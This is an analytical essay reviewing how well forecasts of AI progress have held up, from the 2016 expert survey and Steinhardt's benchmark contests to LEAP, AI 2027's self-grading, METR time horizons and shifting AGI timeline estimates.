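A rank correlation measures how well an expected order matches the real one. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table applies it to eight of the 2016 tasks, chosen to include physical work, games, writing, code and mathematics. The years in which the Python and essay tasks were achieved match those in Alexander's table.

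| Task | 50% year, 2016 survey | Expected place | Year achieved | Actual place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 1 | 2019 | 1 |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | 2 | Not yet | 7.5 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 3 | 2021 | 2 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 4 | Not yet | 7.5 |
| Write a high-marked history essay | 2026 | 5 | 2023 | 3 |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | 2028 | 6 | 2026 | 5.5 |
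| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 7 | 2025 | 4 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 8 | 2026 | 5.5 |

Python comes before LEGO in the expected order because it was forecast to take 8.2 years and LEGO 8.4. In the actual order, the two tasks that AI achieved in 2026 tie for places 5 and 6, so each is ranked 5.5. The two tasks it has not yet achieved must come after the six it has, so they tie for places 7 and 8 and are each ranked 7.5.

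For each task one takes the difference d between the two places, squares it and adds up the results, which gives 63. With n tasks, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 378/504 = 0.25.

Adjusting for ties lowers the correlation to 0.24. Laundry and LEGO, both physical tasks, contribute 42.5 of the 63, or about two-thirds of the disagreement. The correlation stays between 0.21 and 0.27 whichever of these two tasks robots manage first, and rises to 0.29 if the race does not count as met.

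Leaving out the unmet tasks would seriously overstate how well the researchers predicted the order, because it would discard the tasks that they expected early and that have not arrived. The six remaining tasks have a correlation of 0.90 between expected and actual order, and a random order would do that well only about one time in 70.

The correlation of 0.24 does not prove that they lacked skill either. With only eight tasks, a random order would score at least that high more than one time in four, and the true correlation over all such tasks could plausibly be anything from about −0.6 to 0.8. The same language models did several of the tasks, so there are fewer than eight independent tests. Levermore's comparison with shuffled dates, which used all 32 tasks, also gave only weak evidence of skill.

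The choice of tasks matters even more. Replacing laundry and LEGO with two on-screen tasks, answering easily googled questions and explaining a game program's moves, raises the correlation to 0.88. The researchers' mistakes in ordering mainly involved physical tasks. They put tasks involving text, code and mathematics in nearly the right order, but expected the hardest of them decades too late.

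## Forecasts a few years ahead, 2021 to 2026: who came closest

The largest errors so far came from forecasts made decades ahead. Since 2021, several groups have asked for forecasts only a few years ahead, mostly of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for AI systems. These forecasts are quick to check, and researchers, professional forecasters and the public have sometimes answered the same questions.

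### Exam questions, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest to predict the best score by any AI system on each of four benchmarks. Two later became standard tests of language models: MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether a system could recognise actions in videos and identify pictures altered to mislead it.

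The forecasters used Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate probabilities. For June 2022 they expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, up from 6.9% when the contest opened. The actual score was 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had thought likely. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, and recognition of the altered pictures improved somewhat more slowly.

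Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, notes that the MATH result came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. But other evidence suggests the result was surprising. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. They had given only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by then, and AI reached that score four years early.

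Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year. The MATH score for June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his median. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd roughly level at the top, followed by AI experts, superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. He was therefore judging his own forecasts, and he used only two benchmarks. The experts and superforecasters had not given forecasts for 2023, so he compared their forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus.

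Those experts and superforecasters had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The outcomes of 38 questions are now known. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI went on to do, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

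| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, which agrees with Steinhardt's ranking. Neither group forecast the Olympiad result well, and the experts' 8.6% was close to Paul Christiano's 8%.

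The climate results suggest caution in crediting the experts with better knowledge. For 2024, climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. Experts in both fields expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate about climate technology. People who work in a field may simply expect more from it. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

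### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The website AI Digest surveyed a very different group about what would happen in 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, compared with 2047 for the published researchers in the 2023 ESPAI.

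| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human expert standard) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
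| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts, especially for scores that change quickly. Only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 percentage points, and the one for SWE-bench was too high. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench because skill at hacking would invite scrutiny.

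The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the actual result because two errors roughly cancelled out. On 20 December, halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a FrontierMath score about twelve times the previous best. The median forecast from people who answered before that day was around 30% too low, and the median from those who answered afterwards was around 10% too high.

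More than a third of respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. For revenue, 58% did. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure based on OpenAI's sales in August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given $19 billion, far below the result, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

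Four more questions were about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose, and OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. However, a company's decision to change a label is harder to predict than a test score.

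Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was likewise almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

### Forecasts that events overtook within months

LEAP began surveying 339 experts in mid-2025, and its first forecasts of AI capabilities quickly went out of date. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought AI would reach 90% by then. Todd reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026.

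In late 2025 LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

That leap was smaller than it sounds, because GPT-5.2 solved five problems in a set of only 15, where each problem was worth almost seven percentage points. One reader of the institute's article pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and together had solved three different problems. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. Although the test was small, the experts had expected AI to need about five years to solve five problems.

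Other forecasts concern the length of software tasks that AI can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. In spring 2026, LEAP asked for predictions of the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median predictions were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

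Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had come third among the 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey, had a similar experience. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the time horizon at 50% success, which is much longer than the horizon at 80%. The best model's 50% horizon was then about five hours. She expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

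In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra had expected the time horizon to rise from five hours to 24 over the year, a little over two doublings, and more than half of that progress had apparently happened within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

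The new estimate was very uncertain, though. METR's 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were barely consistent with a model hardly better than the previous one. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and had guessed many of their lengths. Cotra gave more weight to the model having solved 14 of those 19 tasks at least once than to the estimate itself. She also doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure the best models by December. If it can't, nobody will be able to say exactly how far off her original forecast was.

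### Forecasts that expected too much

The scenario *AI 2027* made many dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue and computing. In February 2026, two of its writers checked the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 50% means that they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then revised it to about 75% in July 2026 with more data. At 75%, something the scenario placed a year after publication would take 16 months.

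The scenario expected SWE-bench scores and OpenAI's market value to rise faster than they did, but it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's market value would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but it reached that level in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year by September 2026, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest company.

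The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions together and then averaged the groups. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had an interest in a high grade, but they chose the method that gave the lowest of the three. Lifland also entered Steinhardt's 2021 contest, where his forecast for MATH was far too low, so his errors have not all been in the same direction.

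Company leaders have missed several public deadlines by more than that. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five, three of them from heads of AI companies. It marked all three as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said AI agents would join the workforce that year.

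A verdict of "missed" does not distinguish a promise fulfilled three months late from one that is never fulfilled. Altman's wording also leaves a lot of room for argument, since he did not say how many agents would have to be working, or how well. Because the site looks for the loudest predictions, three misses out of three are weak evidence of how often company leaders are wrong in general. But the leaders' deadlines were too early in these cases, while the LEAP experts' dates were mostly too late.

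### Was Todd's ranking a fair one?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who is himself a LEAP forecaster, reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had come closest and were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

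The choice of questions may partly explain this result. Many of the forecasts Todd reviewed were for the end of 2026 or for 2030. By October, events could already have shown that such a forecast was too low, but it was too early to show that one was too high. Todd acknowledges that his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue may still prove too high. His questions also lean towards mathematics, coding and revenue, where progress has been fastest.

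AI Digest's survey provides a check, because the organisers fixed its questions in advance and its forecasts had all come due. Five of the seven numerical forecasts were too low, but two of those five, for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were almost exactly right. This is a milder pattern than Todd describes. However, these respondents expected faster progress than almost any other group, so their accuracy fits his view that more cautious groups underestimated progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. More than half a year earlier, AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% by the end of 2025.

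The LEAP errors are also so large that selective choice is unlikely to explain all of them. Experts had expected AI to take about five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took about one. A scenario whose events happen at 75% of the predicted pace is much more accurate than that.

The ranking of the groups is less certain than the overall direction of their errors. Experts did better than the public wherever the two can be compared, although their forecasts of time horizons differed by less than half an hour. Experts also clearly beat superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but their lead has since narrowed. The two groups largely agree on most LEAP questions, and superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on time horizons than experts did. Perhaps the superforecasters learned from 2022, when one tournament participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate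 progress again.

Ranking company leaders first has the weakest support. They answered different questions from everyone else and seldom gave probabilities, so no one can score their forecasts. Counting "six months" as "six to 18 months" also allows them to be wrong by a factor of three, though that may still be a smaller error than the experts made on FrontierMath. The best evidence of accuracy comes from people outside the companies who followed AI closely and gave numerical forecasts, such as AI Digest's respondents and the Metaculus forecasters in Steinhardt's comparison.

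### Benchmarks, jobs and GDP

Todd found that people who badly underestimated what AI could do were still right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026.

Forecasting no large change is easier, though. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. National employment and output also move slowly, so being right about them for a year or two is weak evidence of understanding AI. Longer forecasts will be a better test. The median LEAP expert expects people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies until 2040, roughly the same share as now. The share was 15% in 2019 and 2023.

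It also matters what counts as an effect on output. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from spending on computers, software and data centres. Most forecasters were presumably thinking of the extra work AI would make possible, and that effect was still small.

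Forecasters repeatedly underestimated revenue, another economic measure. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. A company can grow this fast without much visible effect on the economy. The $30.4 billion in AI Digest's survey equals about 0.1% of American output, and some of it came from customers abroad.

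Forecasters also seem to have underestimated the use of AI at work, but uncertainty about the baseline makes this hard to judge. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The organisers had shown them a starting value of 2%, but a later version of the source put the November 2024 value between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, the forecasters overestimated growth even though their forecast was too low, because they expected use to double and it grew by about two-fifths over roughly a year.

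### Two reasons for slow forecasts

Todd attributes his slow forecasts to two mistakes, one of which was expecting AI progress to return to an older, slower trend. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often chose a number halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued.

Cotra did much the same with time horizons. The horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She knew the recent pace might be faster, so she raised her forecast to 24 hours. She gave only about a 20% chance to a horizon of 40 hours, which would have required three doublings in the year, starting from five hours.

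Expecting a return to the long-run trend is often sensible, because a few good months can be luck. The forecasters who answered AI Digest just after o3 made the opposite mistake by assuming too much from one impressive result. Epoch AI's reviewer made the same mistake in May 2025, writing that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Whether to trust the recent trend depends on whether something lasting has changed, such as a new training method, and forecasters can't tell that from the scores alone.

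Todd's other mistake was to expect a score to rise by the same number of percentage points in each period, whatever its level. He came to think that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. But a score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%.

Log-odds solve this problem. The odds of a score p are p / (1 − p), the share of problems a system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor anywhere on the scale. If the odds double, 2% becomes 3.9%, 50% becomes 67%, and 90% becomes 95%. When log-odds rise steadily, scores therefore rise slowly at the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, as benchmark scores often do.

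### FrontierMath and hindsight

FrontierMath seems to be a good example of Todd's point. The best score on it rose from 2% when AI Digest's survey opened in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025.

- The odds rose from 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 to 0.407/0.593 = 0.686.
- In log-odds, that is a rise from −3.89 to −0.38, or about 3.51.
- Adding 3.51 again gives 3.13 (3.14 before rounding), which corresponds to a score of 96% a year later.

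AI reached 94% by September 2026. Somebody who instead added another 38.7 percentage points would have predicted 79%.

But three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 24%. The survey's organisers added this figure to the question, and it is an equally reasonable starting point for a forecast based on progress during 2025. Epoch AI later ran its own test of o3 and got 18.7%. The table shows what each starting score would have implied for the end of 2026.

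| Best score in late 2024 | Adding the same number of percentage points | Adding the same change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 79% | 96% |
| 18.7%, o3 in Epoch AI's test | 63% | 67% |
| 24%, o3 in OpenAI's test | 57% | 60% |

The choice of starting score matters more than the choice of arithmetic. Log-odds add 17 points to the forecast that starts from 2%, but only three to the one that starts from 24%. Starting from 2% assumes that 2026 would bring another leap like o3's, which happened within a few weeks. That assumption was defensible, because AI has often improved in leaps and a trend that excludes them will be too slow. But it was also defensible to leave the leap out, and nobody could have known at the start of 2026 which choice would prove right. The 96% looks impressive mostly because we know the outcome and can now pick it out from the other five answers.

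The 40.7% figure for 2025 and the 94% figure for 2026 come from different versions of the benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share of problems with errors at 42%. Scores rose across the board, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set.

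As a rough calculation, suppose that the old version marked every answer to a faulty problem as wrong. A system that scored 40.7% would then have been right on about 70% of the sound problems, and one that scored 24% would have been right on about 41%. Repeating the rise from 41% to 70% in log-odds gives 89% for the end of 2026, instead of the 60% that the unadjusted scores give. This is an extreme case, since some faulty problems probably had answers that a model could match. Still, it suggests that part of the apparent surprise of 2026 came from repairing the test, and that LEAP's experts, who forecast scores on the old version, were somewhat less wrong than they seem.

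The log-odds rule can be tested on Steinhardt's contest, a case Todd did not pick. MATH scores rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. Repeating that change in log-odds would have given about 93% for June 2023, and repeating the gain in percentage points would have given almost the same. The actual score was 69.6%. In July 2022, Steinhardt had assumed a much smaller gain over the following year, and his median was only slightly too high.

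## What the errors imply for forecasts of human-level AI

Nobody can yet check how accurate the predicted dates for human-level AI are, because no system can do everything people can do. Forecasters can only learn from their errors on narrower milestones, and they have drawn very different lessons from them. Some conclude that human-level AI will also come sooner than expected. Others point out that machines have already passed several milestones that were supposed to signal human-level AI, and it did not follow. Others doubt that the predicted dates were ever very informative.

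### Moving the dates earlier

The argument for earlier dates is that forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve at exams, code and mathematics probably made the same mistake in their dates for human-level AI. Eli Lifland revised his forecast for this reason in July 2022. After badly underestimating scores on MATH and MMLU, he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050.

Lifland works with Daniel Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. The table shows the year by which each man gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Most of the figures come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

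| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some early entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave for 2040.

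Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, counting two moves in 2024 that the table leaves out. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so five moves in the same direction suggest that Lifland reacted too little each time. But it would have been wrong to expect another move earlier, because both men moved their dates later during 2025.

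They had several reasons. Lifland and a colleague had persuaded Kokotajlo that a large gap remains between scoring high on benchmarks and doing real work. Gains from the first stage of training language models also seemed to be slowing. Lifland found errors in the group's forecasting model and considered evidence that AI tools could slow people down. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment in which METR found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) likewise lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress.

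In April 2026 the dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his 50% date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizons doubled every four months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

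By a rough calculation, these two changes move the date from autumn 2031 to autumn 2029, mostly because of the faster doubling. The 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours in April 2026. Reaching three years of work, or 6,000 working hours, takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Reaching 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate. Kokotajlo's own date is more than a year earlier still, because the doublings themselves speed up in his model, an assumption that no milestone reached so far has properly tested.

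### The update of November 2026

The group's next large revision followed METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes. METR used an internal index that combines the results of Anthropic's models on many tests. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% range for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

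Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on these figures AI's contribution had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Kokotajlo and his co-writers now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group made that assumption explicit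 only in August, so its older dates are not fully comparable.

When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and someone then estimates that it has happened, either the model or the estimate may be wrong. METR called the 80% figure a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence that more computing power could not explain the speed-up. If the rise were only 1.1 times, AI's contribution would be about 8%, which would hardly justify a new date. The central estimate is still some evidence, so moving the dates earlier was reasonable, but how far to move them depends on what the index measures.

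### Whether the gains carry over

Most of the tests in Anthropic's index have clear goals and results that a program or person can check, and AI has already improved quickly on such tasks in mathematics. A system might improve twice as fast on these tasks but hardly any faster at choosing a research question or managing a long negotiation.

The date for human-level AI depends on the last task AI masters. Suppose a definition covers 100 tasks and AI masters 90 of them ten years earlier than forecast. If it masters the other ten on time, human-level AI also arrives on time. Under the definition of HLMI used in ESPAI, those ten could include wiring a house. The AI Futures Project's definition covers only cognitive work, so it doesn't require robots, but it still includes many tasks that are hard to check.

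In early 2026 the group's own grading of *AI 2027* showed such a gap. Events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. But according to a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, that figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The group estimated that AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's writers replied that company revenue, which depends on useful work, had since overtaken the prediction. METR's report suggests that the research speed-up has also grown a great deal since then, but that estimate is based on the index of checkable tests, so it can't settle the argument.

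The best answer to this objection is that AI capable of doing AI research might find ways to train models for work that is hard to check, and the remaining tasks would then follow quickly. The research itself also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this judgement, but again on tasks with verifiable answers.

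### Signals that human-level AI was near

Early AI researchers had a similar hope for chess. They believed that whoever understood how great chess is played would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour, according to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) review of past forecasts, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but human-level AI did not follow.

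A broader test comes from the January 2011 conference in Oxford, where Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants whether any milestone would make them expect human-level AI within five years. They defined human-level AI as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They published 24 answers. Two people named no milestone, and another wrote that AI had already passed the milestone.

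The table sorts the answers that are easiest to judge. Most of the verdicts are debatable because each respondent wrote only a few words.

| Answer in 2011 | Status in December 2026 | Five years end in |
|---|---|---|
| "Already passed" | Met by 2011, in the respondent's view | 2016 |
| An AI wrote the world's best chess program | Loosely met in 2017, when AlphaZero taught itself to play | 2022 |
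| Understanding how to build general, flexible representations across many domains | Arguably met around 2020, with large language models | 2025 |
| AI computer scientists that develop very useful new algorithms | Arguably met in 2025 | 2030 |
| Passing the Turing test | Met in 2025 for short conversations | 2030 |
| AI mathematicians as good as the best people | Arguably met in 2026 | 2031 |
| Winning an Oxford Union-style debate | Not shown | – |
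| A human-level AI researcher | Not met | – |
| Emulating the brain of a mouse, dog or monkey | Not met | – |
| Agreement on the core algorithms of the human brain | Not met | – |

Only the answer "already passed" has clearly proved wrong. On a loose reading, the answers about chess and representations have too. On a stricter reading they may still hold, because people wrote AlphaZero's code and researchers still argue about how well anyone understands what language models learn.

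Ten of the 21 people who named a milestone mentioned emulating a brain or matching an animal such as a rat or an ape, neither of which has happened. They expected AI to match increasingly intelligent animals before it matched humans, which would have given plenty of warning. Instead, AI learned to prove famous theorems while nobody had come close to emulating a mouse's brain. Someone still waiting for a rat-level machine could easily miss the arrival of human-level AI, because a milestone gives warning only if AI has to pass it before reaching human level.

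In *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, probably 2023), Newman argues that AI can pass a milestone that turns out to mean little, because people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Designers can't learn how a self-driving car handles rubbish on the road until it can stay in its lane, and the car can't drive far enough to meet many fire engines until it can handle rubbish. Nobody he knew of had predicted that people would disable driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. He sees the same pattern in cancer research, where each new treatment has exposed another difficulty.

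Newman also gives the examples of chess and an advanced school biology exam. The exam had seemed to require reasoning, but Newman thought GPT-4 passed it largely with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge. On this view, each success shows that the task was easier than it looked and that human-level AI involves more than people had realised. Forecasts that simply extrapolate current progress will therefore tend to give dates that are too early. Newman expected AGI to take decades, although he warned that AI might master individual tasks unexpectedly soon.

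The warning about individual tasks has held up very well, but his reasons for expecting human-level AI to take decades have held up less well. He noted that the tasks AI had mastered could each be done in minutes, in a single pass, and he didn't expect larger versions of the same models to progress to long creative work. By 2026 AI agents were spending days on a single proof. Companies had added new training methods by then, so this doesn't refute his claim that size alone wouldn't be enough, but it does weaken the forecast he based on that claim.

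He also wrote that the finish line seems to recede almost as fast as AI approaches it. In the ESPAI surveys, however, the expected wait for HLMI nearly halved between 2016 and 2023. The AI Futures Project's forecasts fit his description better, because the project moved its dates later in 2025.

It is too early to say whether human-level AI will soon follow the most impressive milestones. Suppose that in 2011 someone gave an 80% chance that human-level AI would arrive within five years of a machine passing the Turing test, with every part of the five years equally likely. About a third of that period has passed since the Turing test results of spring 2025. The person originally gave a 53% chance of arrival in the remaining two-thirds and a 20% chance of no arrival within the five years. They should therefore now give 53/(53 + 20), or about 73%, which is only slightly lower than 80%. The absence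 of human-level AI would be strong evidence against treating the Turing test as a sign of its approach only near the end of the five years.

### How much the dates tell us

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) makes the best-known case that dates for human-level AI carry little information. It uses 95 predictions made since 1950, from a database that the Singularity Institute compiled. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one date, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years or more, and about a third lay 16 to 25 years after the prediction. A date in that range is close enough to make the work seem important, but few people will check whether it was right. The data did not support another popular theory, that predictors place AI just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the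 predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Katja Grace showed that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction. One possible entry was "expert authority", and they had treated the 62 predictions with that entry as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

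Armstrong then compared four groups of predictors:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, so the claim that expertise makes no difference to the dates is wrong. But the table doesn't show that any group is more accurate, since the AGI researchers' early dates could reflect either optimism or knowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND published in 2026, still quotes the mistaken finding about experts without the correction.

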